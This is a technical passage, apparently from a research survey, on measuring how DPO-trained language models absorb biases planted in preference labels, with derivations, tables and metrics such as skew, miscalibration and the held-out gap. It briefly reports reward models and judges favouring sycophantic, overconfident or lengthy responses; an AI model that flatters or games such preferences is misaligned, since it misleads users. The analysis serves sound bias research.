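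The reason is that pooling averages the probabilities, not the biases. The researchers set the average biases of classes A, B and C to 2.5, −0.5 and 1.0, which have a mean of 1.0. Annotators with exactly these biases would pick the black-coded name 92%, 38% and 73% of the time, for an average of 68%, which is only 0.74 in log-odds. Compared with class C, the strong bias of class A adds 19 percentage points and the opposing bias of class B removes 35, although both differ from class C by 1.5 in log-odds. Class A's bias adds less because its probability is close to the 100% limit.

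Differences in quality have the same effect. Suppose every annotator has a bias of 1.0, but the response with the feature is better by 2 in half the pairs and worse by 2 in the rest. It wins 95% of the first group and 27% of the second, or 61% overall, so the pooled log-odds are 0.45. In Signed-UltraFeedback, the log-odds for woman-coded names fall from 0.95 on swap pairs to 0.71 on all discordant pairs. Pairs of equal quality are therefore the best ones for checking the size of a planted bias. Even with these pairs, a study with mixed annotators should report both their average bias and the pooled figure, because the pooled figure describes the labels used to train the model.

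### Why the dose needs two numbers

Log-odds describe how strongly the labels favour a feature when only one response has it, but they don't say how often that happens. If $d$ is the discordant share and $p$ is the share of discordant pairs that the response with the feature wins, the mean feature difference between chosen and rejected responses is

$$\mu_s = d\,(2p-1)$$

If the two responses in each pair are equal in quality, the bias is 1.0 and half the pairs are discordant, the mean is $0.5 \times (0.73 - 0.27)$, or about 0.23. If only a tenth of the pairs are discordant, the same bias gives a mean of about 0.05. Moya and colleagues use this mean in their analysis of how DPO learns spurious features.

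Two features can have similar log-odds but very different mean feature differences. In MultiPref, the dataset with real annotators, longer responses win their discordant pairs with log-odds of 0.99, and responses with Markdown win theirs with log-odds of 0.98. But 58.7% of the votes are on pairs that are discordant for length and only 26.4% are on pairs that are discordant for Markdown, so the mean feature difference is about 0.27 for length and 0.12 for Markdown.

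Reporting the share of biased pairs is also not enough without the log-odds. Shuieh and colleagues, for example, report the amount of bias as 10% and 90% of the data. A keyword might appear in only the chosen response in 10% of pairs. If it appears nowhere else, the response with the keyword is always chosen over one without it, and the log-odds are infinite. If it also appears in one response of each remaining pair, and that response is chosen half the time, the response with the keyword is chosen in 55% of all pairs and the log-odds are 0.20.

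For a feature like length, the discordant share also depends on how the feature is defined. Ferrara and colleagues call a response long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. Raising the ratio to 3 would cut the discordant share from 58.7% to 21% but leave the log-odds almost unchanged, at 1.05. If they had called the longer response in each pair long, 99.5% of comparisons would have been discordant, leaving almost none for measuring how annotators judge quality alone.

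Natural data can suggest realistic sizes for a planted bias. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), people preferred the longer output 62% of the time (0.49 in log-odds) and outputs with lists 69% of the time (0.80). Some of that preference may reflect better answers, so these figures are only a rough guide. A planted bias of 1.0 in log-odds is somewhat stronger than either and close to the preference for length in MultiPref.

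### What to record

Anyone repeating the study needs the share of discordant pairs, the definition of the feature, and the log-odds in the final labels, preferably both for equal-quality pairs and for all discordant pairs. They also need to know how the feature relates to quality, because Moya and colleagues show that a model can learn a spurious feature that is correlated with quality even when the feature's mean difference is zero.

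For example, suppose the chosen response has the feature and is better by 2 in half of the discordant pairs, while in the other half the rejected response has the feature and the chosen one is better by only 0.5. The feature appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, so the mean feature difference is 0. But the average product of the feature difference and the quality difference is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, because the quality difference is larger when the chosen response has the feature. Assigning the feature at random within each pair should keep this average near zero, and the builder can check it before training.

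The data should record each vote in its own row, with the identity of its annotator. Without identities, nobody can tell a weak shared bias from strong biases that oppose each other. Combining votes also changes the size of the bias. If three annotators, each with a bias of 1.0 in log-odds, vote on pairs of equal quality, the marked response wins 73% of the single votes but 82% of the majority decisions, which raises the log-odds from 1.0 to 1.5.

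A study also needs a control set of pairs whose labels contain neither flips nor planted bias. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues set aside 20% of the comparisons with clean labels for tuning every method, and scored the methods on another 5,000 clean comparisons. The control set should resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used clean pairs to search for length-biased labels, their detector scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With clean pairs from a different dataset, the score fell to 0.62. Their clean set for length contained only pairs in which a concise response had won. This helps a search for biased labels, but it would make a poor neutral test because a model that always preferred short answers would do well on it. In a neutral set, the feature appears about equally often in winning and losing responses.

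Finally, the study should record separate random seeds for drawing the annotators, drawing their votes or flips, and training the model. With twenty annotators in a class and a standard deviation of 0.8, the draw of annotators alone will typically move the class average about 0.18 from its target. Class A's bias towards woman-coded names came out at 0.98 instead of 1.2. Ferrara and colleagues trained each model with three seeds on the same set of votes, so their intervals do not show how much the results would change with a different sixty annotators.

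## Why DPO learns a planted bias

When the strength of a planted bias is known, simple algebra can predict how much of it DPO should learn. Moya and colleagues derived this prediction for a log-linear policy, which scores each response by adding up weighted features and is much simpler than a neural network. The algebra shows how a bias in the labels becomes a bias in the model, and why a bigger dataset does not remove it.

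### DPO as logistic regression

A log-linear policy represents each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called features, such as how accurate the response is and how many bullet points it has. The policy gives the response a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y))$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. Training changes only the weights.

Let $v$ be the change in the weights since the reference policy. The implicit reward of a response is then $\beta\, v \cdot \phi(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels within a pair. If $\Delta$ stands for the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features, the DPO loss becomes

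$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, v \cdot \Delta)\big]$$

This is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, applied to the differences between two responses. The quantity $\beta\, v \cdot \Delta$ is the margin, the log-odds that the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, v \cdot \Delta)\,\Delta\big]$$

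At the start of training $v$ is zero, so the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is one half for every pair and the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta]$ is the mean feature difference. If chosen responses contain more lists than rejected ones, the first update raises the weight on lists. Later updates could undo this, so whether the trained model favors lists depends on the weight at convergence.

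### The equilibrium

For small margins, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. Putting this into the gradient gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma v, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \Delta^\top]$$

The second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ has the average squared difference of each feature on its diagonal. Its other entries are the average products of two different features, which are positive when the response that is ahead on one feature tends to be ahead on the other. The weights stop moving when the gradient is zero:

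$$\Sigma v = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Now take just two features, quality ($q$) and a spurious feature ($s$). Scale both so that their average squared difference is 1, and call the average product of the two differences $\rho$. Solving the equations gives

$$v_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_q}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad v_q = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_q - \rho\,\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}$$

The spurious weight can differ from zero for two reasons. The first is mean bias, where the feature is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, so $\mu_s$ is not zero. The second is what Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, where the feature is correlated with quality, so $\rho$ is not zero and the term $\rho\,\mu_q$ remains even when the feature is equally common in chosen and rejected responses. The weight is zero only if the two terms cancel.

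Suppose the mean differences are 0.10 for quality and 0.08 for the spurious feature, with $\rho = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The equations are

$$v_q + 0.3\,v_s = 2.0, \qquad 0.3\,v_q + v_s = 1.6$$

and the solution is $v_q = 1.67$ and $v_s = 1.10$. The spurious feature ends up with two-thirds as much weight as quality. For two responses that are alike except for a spurious difference of 1, training triples the policy's odds of writing the one with more of the feature, because $e^{1.10}$ is about 3.

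The table repeats the calculation with smaller spurious means and everything else unchanged.

| Spurious mean $\mu_s$ | Quality weight $v_q$ | Spurious weight $v_s$ | Effect on the odds of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.67 | 1.10 | × 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 2.00 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 2.20 | −0.66 | × 0.52 |

In the last row, the feature is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, yet the model learns to avoid it because DPO gives more influence to pairs the model has trouble ranking. When the chosen response has the feature, it also tends to be clearly better, so the model soon ranks the pair correctly and learns little more from it. When the rejected response has the feature, the gap in quality tends to be smaller, so the pair keeps its influence for longer. Pairs of this second kind therefore have more effect on training and push the feature's weight down.

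### Fair labels and biased labels

The middle row is more than a curiosity. Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a unit of quality worth $a$ in log-odds and a unit of the spurious feature worth $b$. For small margins, the mean differences in their labels are

$$\mu = \frac12\,\Sigma \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

and the equilibrium becomes $\beta v_q = a$ and $\beta v_s = b$. The implicit reward therefore values each feature exactly as the annotators did. The first row of the table is what annotators with $b = 0.11$ would produce, and the last row implies a slight dislike of the feature, with $b = -0.07$.

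If $b$ is zero, $\mu_s$ equals $\rho\,\mu_q$ and the two terms cancel. Fair annotators always produce this cancellation, as long as the model has access to everything about quality that they responded to. Such cancellations are otherwise exceptional: Moya and colleagues proved that the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero, meaning that they are infinitely rare among all possible datasets. In this idealised case, a control set with no planted bias leaves no spurious weight, and a planted bias of $b$ adds exactly $b$ to the implicit reward.

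Real models measure quality less precisely. If the labels stay fair, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, but the model's measure of quality contains as much noise as signal, the average squared difference in measured quality doubles to 2, while the mean differences stay at 0.10 and 0.03. The solution is now $v_q = 0.95$ and $v_s = 0.31$, so the spurious feature gets about a third as much weight as quality, although no annotator favoured it. The model uses the feature to compensate for the noise in its measure of quality. This kind of leakage is likely in practice, because a language model can detect a bulleted list far more reliably than an error in chemistry. A study should therefore subtract what the model learns from the control set before attributing the rest to the planted bias.

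Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, the labels depended only on quality, but the spurious features were correlated with it. The weights on those features rose at first and then gradually fell, but they were still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. The initial rise is the first-update effect described above, and it takes many more updates to reverse.

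### Why more data from the same source does not help

Let $P$ be the distribution of pairs in training and $Q$ the distribution where the model will be used. Write $J_Q(v)$ for the average log-probability that a model with weights $v$ gives to the correct labels under $Q$. Three sets of weights matter here: $\hat v$, learned from $n$ training pairs; $v_P$, which unlimited data from $P$ would give; and $v_Q$, the best weights for $Q$. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall into two parts:

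$$J_Q(v_Q) - J_Q(\hat v) = \underbrace{J_Q(v_Q) - J_Q(v_P)}_{\text{shift error}} + \underbrace{J_Q(v_P) - J_Q(\hat v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

As the dataset grows, $\hat v$ approaches $v_P$ and the estimation error goes to zero. The shift error does not depend on $n$, so more data from $P$ does not change it.

In the two-feature example, the implicit reward for the spurious feature is $\beta v_s = 0.11$. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.07, so a single training run could easily show no bias by chance. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.007, so the extra data makes the bias more consistent across runs without reducing it.

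The harm depends on $Q$. The average margin in the example is 0.025, and about a third of it comes from the spurious feature. If the feature stops favouring either side, the average margin falls by that third, and if the correlation reverses, it falls by about two-thirds. Even a feature that averages out to zero under $Q$ makes individual rankings noisier. But if the relationship between the feature and the labels stays as it was in training, the spurious weight does not harm the model's predictions.

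That last point holds for a model that ranks pairs, but not for one that generates text. A policy that puts weight on a spurious feature produces more of that feature on ordinary prompts, even without a distribution shift. This happened with the models that Ferrara and colleagues trained on signed responses.

More data of the same kind does not reduce the shift error, which Moya and colleagues call irreducible, but data in which the feature and the label are related differently can. Randomly labelled ties, covered in a later section, are based on this idea.

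### What the votes cannot settle

So far we have assumed that the spurious feature has no value. Votes cannot confirm this, because a bias that every annotator shares looks the same as real value. Ferrara and colleagues proved that, when enough annotators judge the same pairs, the votes determine everything about the annotators' biases except the size of the shared bias. The proof has three steps.

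1. The log-odds of each vote are the reward difference plus, in a discordant pair, the annotator's bias $\theta_k$. The loss is strictly convex in these log-odds, so any two explanations that fit the votes as well as possible must give every vote the same log-odds.
2. Compare two such explanations on one discordant pair. If they disagree about annotator $k$'s bias, they must disagree about the reward difference by the opposite amount. But the reward difference is the same for everyone who judged the pair, so the biases of all those annotators must change by the same number.
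3. Suppose that annotator 1 shares a discordant pair with annotator 2, who shares another with annotator 3, and so on through the whole pool. Then one number $c$ applies to everybody. The second explanation lowers every bias by $c$ and raises the reward of every response with the feature by $c$.

If the annotators split into groups that never judge the same discordant pair, each group has its own unknown $c$, and we cannot use the votes to compare annotators from different groups. Assigning annotators to pairs at random normally avoids this.

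Ordinary DPO has no term for an annotator's bias, so it treats the whole shared preference as evidence of quality. A loss with a separate bias term can attribute part of that preference to bias, but someone still has to decide how much of it reflects quality.

### From a bias in the labels to the policy's odds

A modest bias in the labels can become an extreme one in the policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal policy's log-odds between two responses as the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. So if two versions of a response differ only in the feature, adding $c$ to the implicit reward for the feature multiplies the policy's odds for the version that has it by $e^{c/\beta}$.

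For a bias of 1.0, the result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Rate of the feature, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy would choose the favoured version as often as the annotators do. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it would almost never write the other version. A small $\beta$ only weakly penalises drift from the reference policy, so even a slight gain in reward leads to a large change in behaviour.

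How often the trained policy shows the bias also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy's log-odds of using an emoji are −12, it uses one about 6 times in a million. Learning the full bias of 10 raises the log-odds to −2 and the rate to 12%, so the trained policy still usually leaves the emoji out. Yang and colleagues show more generally that the optimal policy can still favour the rejected response if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough.

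Actual training stops well short of these values. Ferrara and colleagues' larger model, with 8 billion parameters, raised the probability of woman-coded names from 0.465 to 0.967, a shift of about 3.5 in log-odds, or 0.35 after multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$. The votes favoured those names by 0.95 in log-odds in equal-quality pairs, so the policy had learned a little over a third of the bias. Its final odds were about 29 to 1, not thousands to one. Most of this difference is hard to see in the attribute rate, because 0.967 and 0.99995 both look like near-certainty.

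Part of the explanation, as Yang and colleagues point out, is that each pair's influence shrinks as its margin grows. If the version with the feature wins 73% of equal-quality pairs, the net push towards the feature is proportional to $0.73 - \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward the feature has gained so far. This difference falls from 0.23 at the start to 0.14 when $m$ reaches 0.35 and 0.02 when $m$ reaches 0.9.

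But at 0.35 the push still has about 60% of its original strength, so the policy was far from settled. The larger reason is probably that training was too short. Ferrara and colleagues ran 1,000 updates of 32 votes each, at a low learning rate that fell towards zero on a fixed schedule. In a separate experiment, they tried to move the smaller model's odds on woman-coded names by a chosen amount, again in 1,000 updates. When they aimed for a change of 3.39 in log-odds they got 2.24, and when they aimed for 5.13 they got 3.79. They attribute the shortfall to the training budget.

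The share of a bias that a model takes up can vary between biases, even within one run. In the smaller, half-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about a third for woman-coded names and about two-thirds for black-coded ones. Researchers can therefore use the equilibrium to predict where DPO is heading, but not how far it will get in a given number of steps. Two studies with the same dose can report different amounts of bias because one trained for longer, so a study needs to report $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of updates along with the dose.

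### How far the assumptions hold

The equilibrium equation assumes small margins. The straight-line approximation to $\sigma$ is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, but by up to 0.12 for margins up to 2. The doses in planted-bias studies are often near the edge of this range. The equation understates strong biases. For a feature that is either present or absent, in pairs of equal quality, a planted bias of 1.0 gives an equilibrium value of 0.92, and a bias of 2.0 gives 1.52. The equation is unnecessary in this simple case because the exact optimum is the log-odds of the votes.

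Moya and colleagues checked the approximation on simulated data with five quality features, five spurious ones and 10,000 pairs, repeating each run with 30 seeds. When the margins stayed below 1 throughout training, the spurious weights ended close to the predicted size. In another simulation, where the labels rewarded both kinds of feature and the margins grew well past 1, the equation predicted weights that were too small. The factor $\tfrac14$ in the gradient is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, and the slope is lower for larger margins. Replacing $\tfrac14$ with the average slope over the actual margins corrected the prediction.

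The derivation also assumes that people's true preferences stay the same when the spurious feature changes and quality does not. The feature may still sway annotators, but it must not make a response better. This assumption holds by design for a random signature but is doubtful for length.

A linear reward model learns a planted bias for the same reasons DPO does, because fitting it to the same pairs is the same problem as DPO with $\beta = 1$ and reference weights of zero.

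The least realistic assumption is that the features are fixed. A neural network has to build features from the text instead of receiving "quality" and "list" as inputs with one weight each, and those features can change during training.

To test this, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network to score responses represented by lists of numbers. Each response had a hidden quality, which determined the labels through the Bradley-Terry model. Ten features reflected this quality with added noise. Ten spurious features and one shortcut were also correlated with quality during training, but had no effect on the labels. A second network with fixed random weights then scrambled all 21 numbers, so the scoring network received none of them directly.

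The network still relied heavily on the spurious features. It was about 70 percentage points more accurate on pairs where these features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted with it. When the researchers reversed the correlation, the network picked the worse response about 75% of the time. This rate stayed roughly level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, as the argument about shift error predicts. Moya and colleagues found similar failures in a language model that chose between hotels, an experiment that belongs in the discussion of ties.

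The neural-network test, however, used fair labels. No simulated annotator gave the spurious features a bonus, so the test measured leakage rather than planted bias. The set-up also made leakage very likely. The shortcut had a noise level of 0.15, against 1.0 for each genuine quality feature, and was probably the best single guide to quality in the training data, so a network that ignored it would have predicted the labels less well. The experiment is good evidence that more data does not remove this kind of dependence in a non-linear model, but a weaker or noisier shortcut might have produced a much smaller effect.

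## Measuring how much of the bias a model has taken up

After training, a researcher needs to measure the model's bias and compare it with the known bias in the labels. The bias can appear in what the model writes, in how it scores other models' responses, and in the mistakes it makes when the biased feature no longer correlates with quality. These measurements sometimes give different results, even for the direction of the bias, so a study needs several of them.

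### The attribute rate

The simplest measurement is the attribute rate, the share of a model's own outputs that carry the feature. For outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$, with $\delta$ equal to 1 when the feature is present,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta(y_i)$$

For length, the average number of tokens takes the place of $A$. The rate means little without a baseline, so the researcher also measures the reference policy on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The share of DPO's shift that a correction removes is then

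$$\frac{A_{\text{DPO}} - A_{\text{corrected}}}{A_{\text{DPO}} - A_{\text{ref}}}$$

Suppose the reference policy uses lists in 50% of its answers, DPO raises this to 90%, and a corrected version of DPO raises it to only 60%. The correction removed $(0.90-0.60)/(0.90-0.50)$, or 75%, of the shift.

The same correction removed 82% of the shift when measured in log-odds. The two scales differ most when the rate is close to 0 or 1. One method that Ferrara and colleagues tested lowered the probability of woman-coded names from 0.964 to 0.927, which removed 8% of the shift in probability but 23% of the shift in log-odds. Probabilities are closer to what users see, while log-odds are easier to compare with the dose.

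The share of the bias removed is useless when DPO barely changes the rate. In the MultiPref experiment, DPO raised the smaller model's Markdown rate from 0.583 to 0.618, with a margin of error of 0.053, so Ferrara and colleagues did not report this share.

### Exact probabilities and matched lengths

Counting features in sampled outputs can distort the rate. For the signed responses, Ferrara and colleagues instead took an answer from the reference policy, cut it off at the signature, and computed the model's probability for each of the 89 first names. They rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, added up those for the woman-coded or black-coded names, and averaged the totals over 300 prompts.

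The smaller reference policy was almost balanced by this measure, with a probability of 0.517 for black-coded names, but 79% of its sampled signatures were black-coded. The sampler drew only from the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the total probability. Many black-coded names share a first word piece, such as "La" or "De", and their combined probability was high enough to keep that piece in the sample pool, while many white-coded names were excluded because they did not share a first piece with other names.

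Sampled rates can also hide differences between models when they are close to 100%. DPO and a weakly corrected model both used black-coded names in essentially all of their sampled signatures, but their exact probabilities of doing so were 0.991 and 0.925. Three names made up 87% of DPO's signatures, so the sampled result depended heavily on how the researchers had classified those three.

The exact probability does not show how often the model signs its answers or which names users would see, so a study should also report the sampled rate. The exact probability requires a feature with a fixed position in the text, so it cannot be used to measure tone or vagueness.

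Markdown needs a different adjustment because long answers contain more of it. Suppose a model uses Markdown in 40% of short answers and 80% of long ones. If half its answers are short, the overall rate is 60%. If a correction makes 80% of them short and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 48%, although the model is no less inclined to use Markdown at a given length. Ferrara and colleagues therefore sorted answers into five length bins and weighted each bin by its share $w_b$ of the reference policy's answers:

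$$A_{\text{matched}} = \sum_b w_b^{\text{ref}} A_b$$

In the example, this gives 60% both times. The adjustment fails if the corrected model writes almost no long answers, because the rate for long answers is then estimated from only a few outputs.

### Scores on counterfactual pairs

A model may favour a feature when it compares responses without writing it more often. To measure this, the researcher scores counterfactual pairs, with $y_i^1$ the version that has the feature and $y_i^0$ the version without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the share of pairs in which the first scores higher the skew:

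$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^1) > r(x_i,y_i^0)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a DPO-trained model, $r$ is the implicit reward. If the two versions are equally good, an unbiased model should have a skew near 50%.

Skew measures the direction of a preference but not its size, so a model that scores the marked version higher by 0.01 in every pair has a skew of 100%. The average score difference measures the size, and for DPO it is in the same log-odds units as the planted bias. If the labels favour a feature by 1.0 in equal-quality pairs and the implicit reward favours it by 0.4, the model has taken up 40% of the bias.

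*DynaCF* (2026) uses two other measures. It rewrites the chosen response to remove surface features, leaves the rejected one unchanged, and records the absolute change in the score margin and whether the rewritten response now scores below the rejected one. The absolute change can detect a model that scores lists higher for some prompts and lower for others, even though these effects would cancel out in an average of signed changes. However, it doesn't show whether the margin rose or fell. The second measure also counts pairs that the model already ranked wrongly before the edit, so a researcher should check the original margin too.

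When the two versions may differ in quality, 50% is no longer the right target, and the researcher needs human votes. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the marked version and 0 if they preferred the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues define miscalibration as the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^1) > r(x_i,y_i^0)\big] - h_i\Big|$$

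The rate at which a model and people disagree can be high even when both choose the biased version equally often. If each chooses it half the time, they may agree on every pair or on none.

### Five features compared with human votes

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Bharadwaj and colleagues used these two measures to test seven existing models, without planting a bias in them, on the pairs they had built for their five features. Four were reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The other three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as judges that compare two responses directly.

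The researchers used 100 prompts for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. Paid crowd workers judged the response pairs for four of the features, but judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so the researchers voted on those pairs themselves.

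The table gives the averages for the four reward models. The published average miscalibration, 39.4%, implies the limit for length.

| Feature | People chose the marked version | Reward models chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | below 44% |
| Structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | over 50% |
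| Sycophancy | more often than the models | less often than people | 40.6% |

Skew alone would have been misleading for two of these features. Lists had the largest skew of the five, with the models choosing them 89.5% of the time, but people liked them about as much. The models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, while people chose it only a fifth of the time. Two unrelated sets of choices with those rates would disagree on 49% of pairs, so the models' choices on jargon were almost useless for predicting what people wanted.

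Human votes are not always the right standard, though. The reward models favored flattering responses less than the crowd workers did, and this difference counts as miscalibration. In a planted-bias study, the researcher knows which response is better and can use that as the standard instead.

The three judges also showed skew and miscalibration. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer, high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found new biases involving answer order and the styles of particular models.

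Bharadwaj and colleagues then searched 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs for the source of the biases. Lists and jargon were more common in the responses that people had chosen. But people tended to reject jargon when the counterfactual pairs isolated it, so jargon in the training data had probably come with something else they liked. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and preferences on the counterfactual pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For length, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67.

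These correlations suggest that reward models exaggerate patterns in their data, but they do not prove it, because nobody trained the same models on data without the imbalance. The correlations also cannot be converted into skew. If each pair contributes one response with the feature and one without, a skew of $s$ gives a correlation of $2s-1$, so the length skews in the table would give correlations of about −0.33 for people and +0.20 for the models. The published values are quite different, so they must come from another calculation or from different votes.

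The vagueness result is the least secure. The people who voted knew the hypothesis, and in the published example the specific answer is prose while the vague one is a bulleted list. These models strongly favour lists, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for list formatting.

The samples are also small. The human figure for length comes from 30 of 89 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of about 24 to 44%. Errors in the human majority would also make even a perfect model appear miscalibrated. If each voter has a 70% chance of picking the option most people would prefer, a majority of three is wrong 22% of the time, and a perfect model would appear 22% miscalibrated. A second set of votes on the same pairs would show how large this effect is. The researchers' proposed fix adds training pairs, so it belongs with other changes to the data.

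### The held-out gap

Ferrara and colleagues use a measure that needs no rewritten responses. They set aside some of the annotators' votes before training and check how often the response with the higher implicit reward is the one the annotator chose. The held-out gap is the difference in this accuracy between discordant pairs and all others:

$$G = \text{Acc}_{\text{discordant}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{other}}$$

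Sharing the annotators' bias helps a model predict their votes, but only when the two responses differ in the feature, so the model's gap is usually positive.

Suppose one response in every pair is better by 0.5 in log-odds, the feature is equally common in better and worse responses, and annotators have a bias of 1.0 towards the feature. Three models that rank the other pairs equally well would score as follows.

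| How the model ranks discordant pairs | Accuracy, discordant | Accuracy, other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By quality plus the full bias | 72% | 62% | +10 points |
| By quality alone | 60% | 62% | −2 points |
| Always against the feature | 28% | 62% | −34 points |

The correction discussed earlier lowered the rate of lists from 0.90 to 0.60, with a reference of 0.50, so a quarter of the shift remains by that measure. But if the corrected model's gap is −34 points, it has learned to rank lists below prose regardless of quality. The two measures can disagree because the rate comes from the model's own outputs and the gap from responses that other models wrote.

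Ferrara and colleagues found a milder case when they added a length penalty to DPO. The smaller model's answers averaged 289 tokens before preference training, 385 after ordinary DPO and 311 with the penalty. The penalty removed only 77% of the increase in length, but the gap went from +0.126 to −0.040, which they interpret as an inverted bias.

The table shows that a gap of −0.04 is weak evidence of overcorrection by itself, since ranking by quality alone can also produce a slightly negative gap. In another experiment, a model adjusted to use woman-coded and man-coded names equally often had a gap of about −0.05. Accuracy below 50% on discordant pairs is a better sign of overcorrection, because a model that ranks by quality should agree with the annotators at least half the time, unless the response with the feature is usually the worse one. In a similar run with the length penalty, this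 accuracy was 47%, which suggests a slight reversal at most. With a penalty four times as strong, accuracy was 29% and answers shrank to 138 tokens, so that model was clearly overcorrected.

The gap can also reveal a bias that the rate misses. In the larger model, DPO raised the Markdown rate only from 0.560 to 0.567, but the gap was 0.067. A gap near zero suggests little bias only if accuracy on the other pairs has not dropped, because a model that guesses on every pair also has a gap of zero.

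### Accuracy when the correlation changes

None of these measures shows how many wrong choices the bias causes. To measure that, the researcher needs test pairs with known quality and three versions of the test set: one where the feature is related to quality as it was in training, one where it is unrelated, and one where the relationship is reversed. A model that ignores the feature scores the same on all three.

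Moya and colleagues ran this test on a language model with about a billion parameters, trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs of their hotel profiles. In the training data, the better hotels also did better on the irrelevant fields, such as building age and lobby size. Each test set had 2,000 pairs.

| Relationship between the spurious features and quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in training | 92.25% |
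| None | 74.00% |
| Reversed | 64.20% |

The model had learned something about quality, or it would have scored far below chance on the reversed set. But it made more than four times as many mistakes there as on the familiar set. Part of this gap may be due to the order of the options. Accuracy on the reversed set was 56% when hotel A was better and 73% when hotel B was, so a study should report the two figures separately.

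The reversed set is a stress test and doesn't predict how a model will perform in practice, because few real features reverse so completely. The test also can't separate planted bias from leakage without a control model trained on fair labels. Moya and colleagues' labels were fair, so all of the loss came from leakage.

### Checking that quality survived

A correction can lower every measure of bias by making the model worse or by stopping it from learning much. Researchers usually check quality by scoring the outputs with a separate reward model. Where possible, they remove the biased feature first, in case that model rewards it too. With signatures removed, Ferrara and colleagues' smaller reference policy scored −3.30, DPO −2.63 and one version of their correction −2.66, so that version kept nearly all of DPO's improvement.

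On MultiPref, where length was not stripped out, the larger model's scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference policy to 6.7 for the method with the longest answers. The proposed correction scored 6.1 and DPO scored 6.5, but we cannot tell whether the correction's answers were worse or only shorter. Stripping also removes only the feature under study, so a judge that favors confident answers will still score them higher.

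The second check is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Ferrara and colleagues estimate it per token, on the trained model's own outputs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens generated and $y_{<t}$ the text before token $t$. A correction with low bias and a KL near zero may simply have undone the training. But a lower KL than DPO's is not suspicious in itself, because the bias is part of what moved DPO away from the reference. When Ferrara and colleagues took a DPO-trained model and changed only its preference between names, its KL fell from 0.037 to 0.022 while its judge score stayed about the same.

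A large KL can also be a sign that training has gone too far. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes how, past some point, further increases in KL make the model worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this pattern for DPO and two related losses in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Two methods at different KL values may therefore differ in quality because one trained further, regardless of how they handled the bias. Saving several checkpoints from each run lets a researcher compare the methods at about the same KL.

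## What different training methods learn from the same biased pairs

Most of the evidence so far comes from DPO, but developers can also use the same pairs for SFT, for KTO, or to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. In theory, these methods should learn a planted bias to different degrees.

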